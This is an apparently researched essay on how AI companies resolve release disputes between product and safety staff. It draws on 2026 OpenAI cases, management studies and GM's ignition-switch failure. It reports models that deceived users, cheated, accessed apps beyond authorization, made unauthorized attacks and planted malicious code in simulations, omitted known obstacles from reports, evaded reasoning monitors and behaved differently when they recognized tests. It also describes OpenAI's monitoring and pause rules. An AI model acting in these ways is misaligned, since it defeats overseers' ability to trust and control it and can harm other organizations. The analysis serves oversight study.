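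By waiting, OpenAI missed a chance to present the model the next day at DevDay, its annual conference for developers, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) also describes users promising to switch to Anthropic's models. But OpenAI still had plenty to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of the month, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before. It had also advertised more than 20 launches for DevDay.

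#### Who decided?

None of the detailed reports identifies who made the decision or which forum heard the researchers. Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press, but she might have done so whether she made it, recommended it or only carried it out. The reports do not mention the Safety Advisory Group, which would normally have made a recommendation.

It is also uncertain which rule the model failed. Deception alone does not cross a threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*. The decision fits better with OpenAI's promise, after the 2025 flattery episode, to treat deception as one of the problems that can block a launch. OpenAI may have applied that rule, a newer one, or no written rule.

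In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but wanted a way to determine how the company had reached it. He noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined its terms for staying within scope and authorization. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people were debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

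#### Worse than what?

Jain compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, so the decision depended partly on how safe the predecessor was. On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute published results for GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. Jackson reports that in simulations the model carried out unauthorized attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive software developers and put malicious code into shared projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

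A company that only requires each model to be no worse than the last can approve a poor model because the previous one was just as poor. It can also reject a model that is safer than most of its competitors' products. Comparing a model with its predecessor is still useful, because it is easier than making an absolute judgment and it reveals when training has made the model worse. But on its own, the comparison doesn't establish that either model is safe enough.

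OpenAI's next releases make its standard harder to work out. It said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while trying to fix the faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 7, 2026) gives an update on the safety of those two models, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 26, 2026) reports safety results for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. Both documents have sections on respecting warnings and avoiding deceptive interactions with users, so OpenAI was testing for problems close to the ones that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

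OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card's findings. On most alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what people want, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

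OpenAI rejected one model partly because it reported dishonestly on its work, then released another, GPT-6.2 Astra, that was also worse than GPT-6 Astra on at least one measure of this. The decisions may be consistent, because the decline may have been much smaller in GPT-6.2 Astra and the company says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. But OpenAI has not published the canceled model's scores, so outsiders cannot compare the two. Mowshowitz is also skeptical of the similar overall results. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in real use.

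The objection clearly changed what the company launched. Its effect on what users eventually received is less certain, because a later model may have replaced GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks anyway.

### What differed between the cases

| Case | Who set the date | When safety staff came in | Criteria set beforehand | Substitute available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Bing, India, 2022 | Microsoft | After the test had started | Board approval, with no known pass mark | The existing Bing | Went ahead without review |
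| Bard, 2023 | Google's leaders | Before launch, but still at work after the announcement | Scores, some of which managers were ready to relax | No chatbot on public release | Limited launch |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | OpenAI's executives | Seven to nine days for the main tests | Yes, in the new framework | GPT-4 Turbo | Launched on time |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Not known | Before launch | None for flattery | The current version | Launched, then withdrawn within days |
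| Open-weight model, 2025 | OpenAI | Before release | Yes, the High thresholds | None from OpenAI | Delayed, then released |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | No public date | Before general release | Unclear | Older Claude models | Restricted to selected organizations |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI | During internal testing | A bar that OpenAI has not published | GPT-6 Astra | Canceled |

Involving reviewers early seems to help. The Indian test left the reviewers with nothing to decide, and Google had already told the public to expect Bard. OpenAI had a target month for GPT-6.1 Astra but had not yet presented the model at DevDay, so it could drop the plan without withdrawing a public promise. But in April 2025, the testers raised concerns before the launch and were still overruled.

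Written criteria had a limited effect. OpenAI had new criteria for GPT-4o, but its leaders left only about a week to apply them. Criteria were more useful for the open-weight model, because testers could determine whether a copy deliberately made dangerous reached the High level. In the flattery case, the lack of a criterion badly weakened the testers' position, because they had only their impressions to set against favorable user data.

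GPT-6.1 Astra is a weak test of whether OpenAI has learned to listen to testers' impressions. According to Jain, the model did badly on alignment tests, so this time the researchers had measurements to support them. A harder test would be a model that experienced testers distrusted despite its excellent scores.

A company loses less by delaying a launch if it has a substitute to offer, but this fits only some of the cases. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it waited, and Anthropic could keep selling its older models, while Google launched Bard when it had no other public chatbot to offer. In the other cases, OpenAI did the opposite of what this pattern would predict. It launched GPT-4o in 2024 even though GPT-4 Turbo was a good substitute, and it launched the flattering update even though the existing version of GPT-4o was a perfect one. It delayed the open-weight model even though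 it had nothing similar to offer developers.

The decisions also became more cautious over time, which could explain most of the pattern. By 2026 the models were more dangerous, the public had read about AI agents breaking into other organizations' systems, and governments were paying attention. Beaumont notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, and that Altman and other industry leaders had called for a slowdown. Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of better procedures from those of greater danger and scrutiny.

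### Why the cases are not a sample

Disputes tend to become public when they go badly or when a company wants credit for how it handled them. Outsiders heard about the Indian test from a former employee, and about Bard and GPT-4o from staff who were unhappy with how their companies had behaved. OpenAI explained the flattering update after millions of people had already seen it. Companies announced that they had delayed the open-weight model, restricted Mythos and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, all decisions that made them look responsible.

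The disputes missing from the public record are probably the ordinary ones. A tester may find a problem that an engineer fixes within days, and no journalist hears about it. A tester may also drop an objection without telling anyone outside the company, and if no visible harm follows, that dispute stays secret too.

The cases that become public can give a misleading picture of how well a company settles these disputes. Suppose Company A settles 80 of 100 disputes well. Its staff tell the press about 5 of the 20 failures, and the company publicizes only 2 of the successes. Company B settles only 20 of its 100 disputes well, but it publicizes 5 of those, and strict confidentiality agreements keep all but 2 of its 80 failures from leaking. The public would think Company B was the more careful of the two.

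OpenAI appears in five of the seven cases, perhaps partly because many of its former employees speak publicly and reporters follow it closely. A company with no known disputes could have an excellent process, a bad process and loyal staff who keep quiet, or a safety team too weak to object.

Reece (2026), in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, suspected that OpenAI had coordinated the *Wall Street Journal* story so that developers would not expect the new model at the next day's conference. This is only a blogger's guess, based on the timing and Jain's interview. Jackson doubts that the cancellation was a publicity stunt, since many people who work on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous, and investors had been reacting badly to news about safety problems. Both could be right, because a company can cancel a model for safety reasons and still announce the decision at a time and in a way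 that suits the company.

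## Which arrangements settle a disagreement on its merits?

In the 1920s the American management writer Mary Parker Follett argued that companies should put conflict to use instead of condemning it. In a passage that Psych Safety (2025) quotes, she compared conflict to friction. Engineers try to get rid of most friction, but a locomotive cannot pull a train without friction between its wheels and the track.

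Follett described three ways to end a dispute. One side can win, both can give something up, or they can find an answer that gives each what it needs. In her example, another reader in a small library room wanted the window open and she wanted it shut. They opened a window in the next room, which gave him the fresh air he wanted and kept her out of the draft.

A release committee can sometimes resolve a conflict by restricting the product, such as by launching a coding assistant that cannot delete files. But when a product lead and a tester disagree about how often the safeguards fail, at least one of them is wrong, and the committee needs a way to find out which.

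### When an argument helps a group

*The paradox of intragroup conflict* (De Wit, 2013) includes a meta-analysis that De Wit published with Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn in 2012. They pooled 116 studies of 8,880 groups and looked at three kinds of conflict. Task conflict is about the content of the work, such as whether a test result is reliable. Relationship conflict is about personalities and values. Process conflict is about who does what, and how.

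In *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, Yuan, Yin and Sun later analyzed 268 samples and added status conflict, in which team members compete for rank and influence.

| Kind of conflict | Correlation with performance, de Wit | Correlation with performance, Yuan and colleagues | Chance that a high-conflict team performs above the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | −0.01 | −0.09 | 47% |
| Relationship | −0.16 | −0.28 | 41% |
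| Process | −0.15 | −0.33 | 39% |
| Status | Not included | −0.38 | 38% |

The last column converts the newer correlations into probabilities, assuming that conflict and performance both follow bell curves. A high-conflict team is one with more of that type of conflict than the median team. If conflict made no difference, each probability would be 50 percent.

Arguing about the task does little harm on average, but the effect varies widely. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the correlation between task conflict and team performance lies between −0.48 and 0.30 in 80 percent of settings. In de Wit's analysis, it was 0.09 for top management teams and −0.21 for teams lower down. The first figure is too close to zero to establish a benefit, but the difference between the two groups is reliable. The results for task conflict were also better in studies that measured decision quality or financial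 results instead of overall performance. This is mildly encouraging for release committees, which consist largely of senior people making decisions.

Disagreement about the work (task conflict) has worse results when team members also dislike each other (relationship conflict). The two were barely correlated in some studies and strongly correlated in others. According to de Wit's estimates, if the correlation between them rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the correlation between task conflict and performance falls by about 0.2. One explanation is that people take a challenge to their opinion as a judgment of their ability. A product manager who hears "your safeguards fail" as "you are careless" will defend herself instead of looking at the failures.

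Even a useful argument can do harm. Groups with more task conflict had less trust, with a correlation of −0.45, so the members of a release committee might make a good decision about one model but find the next meeting harder.

All these figures are correlations, so teams may quarrel because they are failing. The studies also looked at conflict within teams, while product and safety staff usually belong to different teams.

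### Shared goals and a shared identity

Executives often try to end disputes by appealing to a shared goal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered one in August 2026, when the company announced that it had paused some training. "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum," he said, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The same article notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both heading toward stock market listings, which give their staff another shared goal.

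A shared goal helps when one department is pursuing its own targets at the company's expense. A management textbook from OpenStax recommends rewarding contributions to the whole company's objectives, so that groups look for solutions acceptable to all. A shared goal helps much less when people disagree about facts. A product lead and a tester can both put safety first and still disagree about whether a model is safe, and a solution that everyone accepts can still rest on a bad test.

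The survey evidence is modest. Ambrose and Rutherford found that friendlier planning teams collaborated more. But after controlling for collaboration and the other factors, they found no statistically significant link between friendliness and effectiveness, even though they measured effectiveness by how members felt about the process.

### A go-between who makes people face the problem

A go-between understands both departments and has the job of getting them to a joint decision. The classic evidence comes from *Organization and environment* (1967), for which Lawrence and Lorsch used interviews and questionnaires with managers at ten American companies, six making plastics, two making food and two making containers.

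Lawrence and Lorsch asked managers how well a list of proverbs described the way people at their company handled conflict. Some proverbs stood for confrontation, which meant bringing a disagreement into the open and working through it until the facts gave an answer. Others stood for smoothing, which meant playing down differences to keep the peace, or forcing, which meant the more powerful side got its way. The researchers compared the answers with each company's performance, including its growth in sales and profits over five years and the share of its sales that came from new products.

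In all three industries, managers at the more successful companies relied more on confrontation. Their departments cooperated while keeping the differences in outlook that their work required.

The plastics companies, whose products changed quickly, had whole departments of go-betweens, while ordinary managers could do the job in the more stable container business. The effective go-betweens worked in a style about midway between those of the departments they linked. Colleagues listened to them because of what they knew, and the company judged them on the overall result.

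Ten companies are a small sample, and people may find it easier to be frank when business is going well. Still, Lawrence and Lorsch used business results as well as opinions, unlike many later surveys.

The closest published role to a go-between at an AI company is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who shared the release decision with the chief executive under the 2025 policy. But the officer's job was to ensure the company followed its safety rules, so a product manager would reasonably see the officer as on the safety side. A true go-between would also need to know which customers need a feature and how much of the launch could go ahead without it.

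### Evidence that everyone accepts before the argument

Confrontation works only if people have the relevant facts to discuss. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Dissent and Group Decision Quality*, tested how groups use facts that are scattered among their members. The researchers asked 135 groups of three people to choose among four job candidates. Each member received different information, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining what its members knew.

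Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that started out divided did better, even when every member's favorite was wrong, and better still when one member already preferred the best candidate. The divided groups discussed the case more intensively and with somewhat less bias toward what they already believed.

A shared file of evidence, like the common assumptions that Oliva and Watson described at Leitax, is only part of the solution. If everyone on a release committee already favors launching, they have little reason to read the file closely.

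Product and safety staff can also agree before testing on which results would justify delaying a launch. Suppose a product lead says she would accept a delay if a coding assistant wrongly deletes files in more than one task in 1,000, and a safety tester says he would drop his objection if the rate is below one in 10,000. They would then need to argue only about results between those two rates.

The agreement also helps them decide how much testing is enough. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no deletions in 3,000 independent tasks would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. A clean run of 3,000 tasks is therefore good evidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the tester would need a clean run of about 30,000 tasks. If the schedule allows only 3,000, both know before testing starts that even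 a perfect result will not meet the tester's standard.

OpenAI and Anthropic already require reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, which provide a kind of common evidence. But that evidence can have gaps. In the 2025 flattery case, OpenAI had no measurement of flattery to weigh against the favorable user data.

### Criteria and defaults fixed in advance

A criterion is the standard a product must meet to pass review, and a default determines what happens when nobody can prove their case. The default often matters more in a launch dispute, because the evidence is usually incomplete when the company decides.

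OpenAI's 30-minute rule, from August 2026, is an unusually clear default. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something worrying. In that system, detectors first inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it generates. They then pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power.

The most serious alerts concern a probable breach of a critical security boundary. For these, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish "conclusively" that the alert is false before OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A run could therefore continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, even if everyone kept to the schedule.

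OpenAI's rule requires anyone who wants to continue an experiment after an alert to show that the alert is false. Ordinarily, the burden of proof is on whoever wants to stop the experiment, who has to show that it is dangerous. The researchers running the experiment often know best what the model was supposed to be doing, and the rule gives them a reason to provide that information quickly.

To illustrate the value of the change, suppose that 10 of 100 alerts are real, and that within half an hour staff can confirm 4 of them and clear 60 of the 90 false ones. That leaves 36 unresolved alerts, 6 of them real.

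| Rule | Real breaches stopped | Needless pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Pause only if staff show that the alert is real | 4 | 0 |
| Pause unless staff show that the alert is false | 10 | 30 |

OpenAI's rule stops six more breaches but causes 30 more needless pauses, or five for each additional breach stopped. It is the better rule if letting a breach continue does more than five times as much harm as a needless pause. That seems likely when a pause lasts a few hours and the breach could reach another company's systems.

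The rule has weak points. It applies only to the highest level of alert, so a research team tired of interruptions could press for a narrower definition of a critical boundary. Staff also have to judge what counts as conclusive. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described the new procedure as calling for an immediate pause, but OpenAI said only that it "expected" the teams to act. OpenAI's announcement also did not name anyone with the authority to restart a paused run, so the same dispute could recur soon after the pause, with the burden of proof reversed.

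A similar default for launches would need more limits. Delaying a launch for a month costs far more than pausing a run for an afternoon, and a reviewer could block a release indefinitely by raising concerns that nobody can disprove. A company could hold a launch only when the reviewer proposes a test that could resolve the objection, and set a deadline for the test.

Settling these rules early may also make arguments about them more useful. Process conflict is among the most harmful kinds in the meta-analyses, but de Wit cites work suggesting that it may do some good at the start of a project, while the group can still choose how to work. An argument about who may delay a launch could improve the rules if it happens months beforehand, when people don't yet know whose project each answer would help.

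#### When the company rewrites the rule

Rules agreed in advance lose much of their value if a company can change them when they become inconvenient. As Forlini noted, OpenAI had promised to pause development if a model reached the Critical threshold. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Eleven days later, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run and a significant number of Astra workloads remained on hold, while other work on Astra continued under stricter security.

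In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would change the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that many of the dangers were still theoretical when the company wrote most of the text. That is a serious reason to revise it, because people who had never seen a model like Astra could easily have written rules that were too strict in some places and too weak in others. OpenAI had also just strengthened several of its safeguards.

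But OpenAI was now revising the rules while considering a particular model and its revenue. Google faced a similar temptation before it launched Bard. Soon after ChatGPT's success, a manager at Google suggested lowering the passing scores for fairness.

A company can correct bad rules without losing the benefit of setting them early. It could apply tighter rules immediately but relaxed rules only to later models, judging the current model by the old text. If the old text is clearly mistaken, the company could publish the model's results under both versions and name the executive who approved the exception.

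### Making product leaders answer for safety

In Ambrose and Rutherford's survey, joint rewards were most strongly linked with collaboration. The questions covered team rewards for meeting customer service and stock targets, and recognition and money for exceeding the plan's goals. Ambrose and Rutherford suggest tying part of sales managers' pay to stock levels and part of operations managers' pay to customer satisfaction, so that each has a stake in the other department's problem.

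Other research they review is less encouraging. One study of purchasing teams found no significant link between joint rewards and participation. Another found that paying salespeople for their work on forecasts did little to motivate them.

Copying this exchange exactly would be a mistake at an AI company, because it would give testers a stake in launching on time. The change should mainly affect the product side, where part of a leader's pay could depend on how many serious incidents occur in the year after release, or on whether the promised safeguards worked. Microsoft took a related step in 2024 by announcing that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security, though its main concern was attacks on its own systems and customers.

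Such a bonus works well against frequent, visible faults, like deleted files, but much less well against rare disasters. If one release in 50 contains a catastrophic flaw, a product leader who always skips the extra tests will still collect the full bonus 49 times out of 50. She would also have a reason to keep incidents off the record, so the company should not let her team count them.

### Appointed critics and sincere ones

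A devil's advocate is someone a group asks to argue against its preferred choice, whatever that person thinks. Companies like this technique because it guarantees an objection without requiring anyone to be unpopular.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared an appointed devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter. Participants had to decide how much compensation to award in a case. They read arguments that seemed to come from other members of their group, but the researchers had written them all in advance. Two of the supposed members agreed with the participant that the award should be low. A third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere and appointed critics used identical arguments, so any difference in their effect had to come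 from what participants believed about the critic.

Afterward, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The appointed critic had mainly prompted them to find more support for what they already believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then compared a sincere dissenter with devil's advocates whose real opinion matched the role, contradicted it or remained unknown. Judged by the number and quality of the solutions people produced, the sincere dissenter worked better than all three kinds of devil's advocate.

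In Behavioral Scientist's interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth explains that nobody can really argue with someone who is playing devil's advocate, because that person has no belief to defend or change. She also points out that a majority draws its power from being unanimous, so one open dissenter frees others to think for themselves, even if the dissenter is wrong.

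Appointed critics may still have some use. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which people debate two plans built on opposing assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. Both methods use staged dissent, so the result does not undermine the finding that sincere dissent works better.

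AI companies already use appointed critics in red teaming, where people attack a model to find its weaknesses. The experiments on devil's advocates apply only partly to this work, because a red-teamer can bring proof. If she gets the model to write working malware, it does not matter whether she wanted to delay the launch. Sincerity matters more later, when a committee discusses how the malware should affect the release. Instead of assigning someone to object, the chair could ask every member for a written opinion before the meeting and invite whoever has the most doubts to speak first.

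### Should safety staff work inside product teams?

A company can embed safety staff in the teams that build its products or keep them in a separate department. The choice affects most of the other mechanisms, because it determines who sees the evidence early and who can disagree at little risk to themselves.

The best argument for embedding safety staff in product teams is that they can prevent problems instead of reporting them. A tester who sits with the engineers hears about a risky feature early in its design and can suggest a safer version that adds almost no work. She also learns which results to distrust, and colleagues who know her are less likely to take her criticism personally. In the flattery case, the team that worked on ChatGPT's tone reportedly noticed the problem, while OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process.

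The best argument for separation is that people find it hard to object to a project when their manager's success depends on it. An embedded tester may need that manager's support for her next promotion, and after six months of working on the product together, it feels like her own. She may also be the only safety specialist in the room, facing the kind of unanimous majority that Nemeth describes. A separate department can hire, train and promote people for finding faults. The successful companies that Lawrence and Lorsch studied kept their departments distinct in this way and worked hard to connect them.

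A separate department may learn about a model so late that it can only approve or obstruct the launch, and executives can dissolve the department in a single reorganization. Embedded staff may catch a problem early and still lose the argument, as the people who noticed the flattery did.

The strongest design probably splits safety staff into two groups. One group would join the product team during development, while the head of safety would continue to set their pay and promotions. The other group, which had not helped to build the model, would assess it before release. This costs more, and the embedded staff would answer to two bosses, but it still gives safety staff early information without asking them to judge their own work. The evidence for this design comes from research in other settings and a handful of launches, since no published comparison of AI companies isolates the effect of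 where safety staff are placed in the organization.

### How strong is the evidence for each mechanism?

The ranking below is based mainly on how much evidence there is that a mechanism helps people reach the right answer, with little weight given to evidence that it makes meetings more pleasant.

| Rank | Mechanism | Main evidence | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common evidence | An experiment with 135 groups, surveys of planners and the Leitax case | Mostly laboratories and manufacturers, with some support from the flattery case |
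| 2 | Sincere dissent | Several controlled experiments | Laboratories alone |
| 3 | Confrontation, with a go-between where needed | Ten companies, compared partly on business results | Other industries alone |
| 4 | Criteria and defaults fixed in advance | A few launches, with mixed results | Mainly AI companies |
| 5 | Rewards tied to the other side's results | One survey in favor, other studies mixed | Other industries alone |
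| 6 | Shared goals and identity | Surveys of how team members feel | Other industries alone |
| 7 | Appointed devil's advocates | Experiments in which sincere dissenters did better | Laboratories alone |

Common evidence and sincere dissent support each other, since the divided groups in the hiring experiment made better use of what their members knew. They rank above confrontation because researchers randomly assigned people to conditions, which Lawrence and Lorsch could not do with whole companies. But the participants had no careers at stake. A product manager who has promised a launch date may be harder to persuade than someone choosing among imaginary job candidates.

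Criteria and defaults could rank higher because they have the most direct evidence from AI companies. But that evidence comes from very few cases, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule is too new to have much of a record.

AI companies could improve some of this evidence with little effort. A company could choose half of its release decisions at random and, for those, collect members' written opinions before anyone speaks. It could then compare, between the two halves, how many objections came up in the discussion, how many changed the release, and how many described a fault that users later found.

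## How can a forum hide a disagreement instead of settling it?

A release committee can answer only the objections that reach it, so its minutes may show no disagreement even when people disagree. Some people never raise their objections because they expect managers to ignore or punish them. A manager can rule a question out of scope, as Jen Gennai did at Google when she held that Bard's reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to launch. A review can come too late to matter, as with Microsoft's trial of GPT-4 in India. Members can all agree that something needs fixing and then wait for each other to fix it. A company can break up the team that keeps objecting.

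### Eleven years of meetings at General Motors

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars because their ignition switches turned too easily. A bump or a heavy key ring could move the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags did not inflate in a crash. GM eventually paid compensation for 124 deaths.

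GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team conducted more than 350 interviews and reviewed over 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws*.

Valukas told a Senate subcommittee that a single engineer had approved the switch although it fell far below GM's specification (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). By 2004 other engineers knew that the cars stalled, but they did not consider this a safety problem, partly because they did not realize that turning the key also disabled the airbags.

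GM staff told the investigators they had heard from the company both that cost is irrelevant when safety is at issue and that cost is everything. Because the engineers had classified the stalling as a matter of customer convenience, they spent their committee meetings debating whether any repair was worth the money.

Two committees considered changes to cars already in production. Valukas (2014) explains in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* that one, the Vehicle and Process Integration Review, included engineers from many parts of the car so that they could spot a fault in one system that affected another. It was therefore the right group to ask what else fails when the key turns. On March 1, 2005, it received a presentation with two possible "best solutions", neither of which improved the switch. The day before, GM had sent its dealers, but not drivers, a notice about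 the stalling, saying drivers should take unneeded items off their key chains.

Valukas traced what happened after that:

| Year | What happened | Why it did not lead to a recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | The engineer approved a stronger switch for new cars | He kept the old part number, so investigators did not know that the switch had changed |
| 2007 | GM staff began to notice that airbags were failing to inflate | People outside GM connected this to the switch, but GM's staff did not, although the company's own databases could have helped |
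| 2011 | GM staff saw a pattern and suspected the switch, and outside lawyers warned of punitive damages | The investigation languished, and the engineer told colleagues that he had never changed the switch |
| 2013 | An expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took the switches apart and found the difference | GM took another 10 months to recall the Cobalt |

GM employees used the term "GM nod" for when everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan, then left and did nothing. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show that the responsibility belonged to someone else. The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* adds that staff were reluctant to report problems to their superiors or put safety concerns in writing.

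The investigators could not work out who had made the decisions. No single person owned any of them, and the committees rarely kept minutes, according to a passage of the report quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2014). Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes Valukas: "Although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility." Without minutes, a committee could not easily tell what an earlier one had considered, and nobody could later ask a particular person why a repair had not happened.

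Requiring approval from many committees can prevent action even if most of their members want to act. Suppose a repair needs approval from five committees, each with an independent 70 percent chance of approving it. All five will approve it only 17 percent of the time. If any one of them could order the repair alone, it would go ahead more than 99 percent of the time, though the company would also make more unnecessary repairs.

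When GM's committees did nothing, the cars stayed on the road. Similarly, if an AI company's committee doesn't reach a decision about a model already on sale, the model stays on sale. Before a launch, indecision delays the model if the company needs the committee's approval, but if the committee only advises, the company can launch without an answer.

GM had commissioned the investigation, and critics thought the report treated senior managers too gently. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas* (2014) accused Valukas of leaving out material showing that GM's highest managers had regarded engine stalling as a safety defect. If so, some of the people who kept quiet understood at least part of the danger, and better technical knowledge alone would not have made them speak.

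At a U.S. House hearing in June 2014, Representative Diana DeGette objected that the report did not hold any senior leader responsible. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said that 15 people named in the report had left the company, and that GM had moved safety decisions to its highest levels because critical information had not reached senior management. Representative Jan Schakowsky mentioned a press report about a GM employee who had apparently tried to raise the problems and lost his job.

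### Why people keep quiet

Punishing a few people can be enough to make the rest of a company careful. James Detert and Amy Edmondson interviewed nearly 200 people at a large technology company for *Why Employees Are Afraid to Speak* (2007). About half did not feel safe speaking up, and they held back suggestions as well as complaints. Detert and Edmondson point out that the risk of speaking is immediate and personal, while the benefit to the company is uncertain and may come much later.

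Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin asked 40 employees about staying silent at work in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Eighty-five percent recalled at least one time they felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common reason they gave was fear that others would see them in a bad light, which could damage relationships they valued. Others expected that speaking up would make no difference.

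A company needs different remedies for testers who are afraid to object and testers who think objecting is futile. An anonymous hotline may help a tester who is afraid of her manager, but it does nothing for one who has watched the committee hear three objections and launch on time after each. He needs to see an objection lead to a change, or at least receive a proper answer.

In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), Detert and Edmondson later described some unwritten rules that employees follow without thinking. Employees believe, for example, that they should not speak up without solid data or a solution, go over their boss's head, or embarrass the boss in front of others. Each of these rules makes it harder to object to a launch. Early signs of trouble rarely come with solid data, as the testers of the flattering GPT-4o update found. An appeal to the board goes over several bosses' heads.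 Criticizing the model in a release meeting may embarrass the executive who championed it.

Employees probably bring many of these beliefs from earlier jobs, so a chief executive who sincerely invites criticism may still hear very little. Speaking up does not guarantee a result either. Engineers argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and were overruled.

### Who takes the risk of objecting?

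Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people whose job was to bring ethical concerns into product development at technology companies for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. The interviewees described three main obstacles. Their companies focused on product launches, so ethical questions got little priority. The companies also rewarded staff for improving metrics, and ethical problems were hard to quantify. Finally, frequent reorganizations cut the interviewees off from the knowledge and relationships their work depended on.

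The companies had published principles, but a worker who wanted a product team to follow them often had to persuade its members personally. If that went badly, the worker took the blame. Ali and colleagues found that workers took great personal risks by raising ethical issues, especially if they came from marginalized backgrounds.

Two years earlier, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) had interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organizations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Much of the responsible AI work they described was reactive, with companies often acting only after pressure from customers or the press. Some practitioners did this work on top of their official jobs and got little credit for it under the company's usual performance measures. Someone in that position can lose a good deal by delaying a product to improve it, and has almost nothing to gain.

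Both studies are small, and people with frustrating experiences may be more willing to give interviews. The interviewees mostly worked on issues such as fairness, before most AI companies had published rules for dangerous capabilities. A tester who can point to a written threshold in a safety framework is in a stronger position than they were, but the framework is little help if it does not measure what she is concerned about.

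### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

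OpenAI said the three researchers had handled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation. After the researchers published their letter on October 8, OpenAI replied that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It also said it encourages spirited debate about safety and does not dismiss people for raising concerns, as The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026) reported. It added that its work depends on "a high degree of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

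The researchers each gave a different account:

- Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that the investigation had no precedent and that he tried to follow the policies as they stood at the time.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. He wrote that he had coordinated this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.
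- Wang said that OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She opened a sensitive message by accident and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes.

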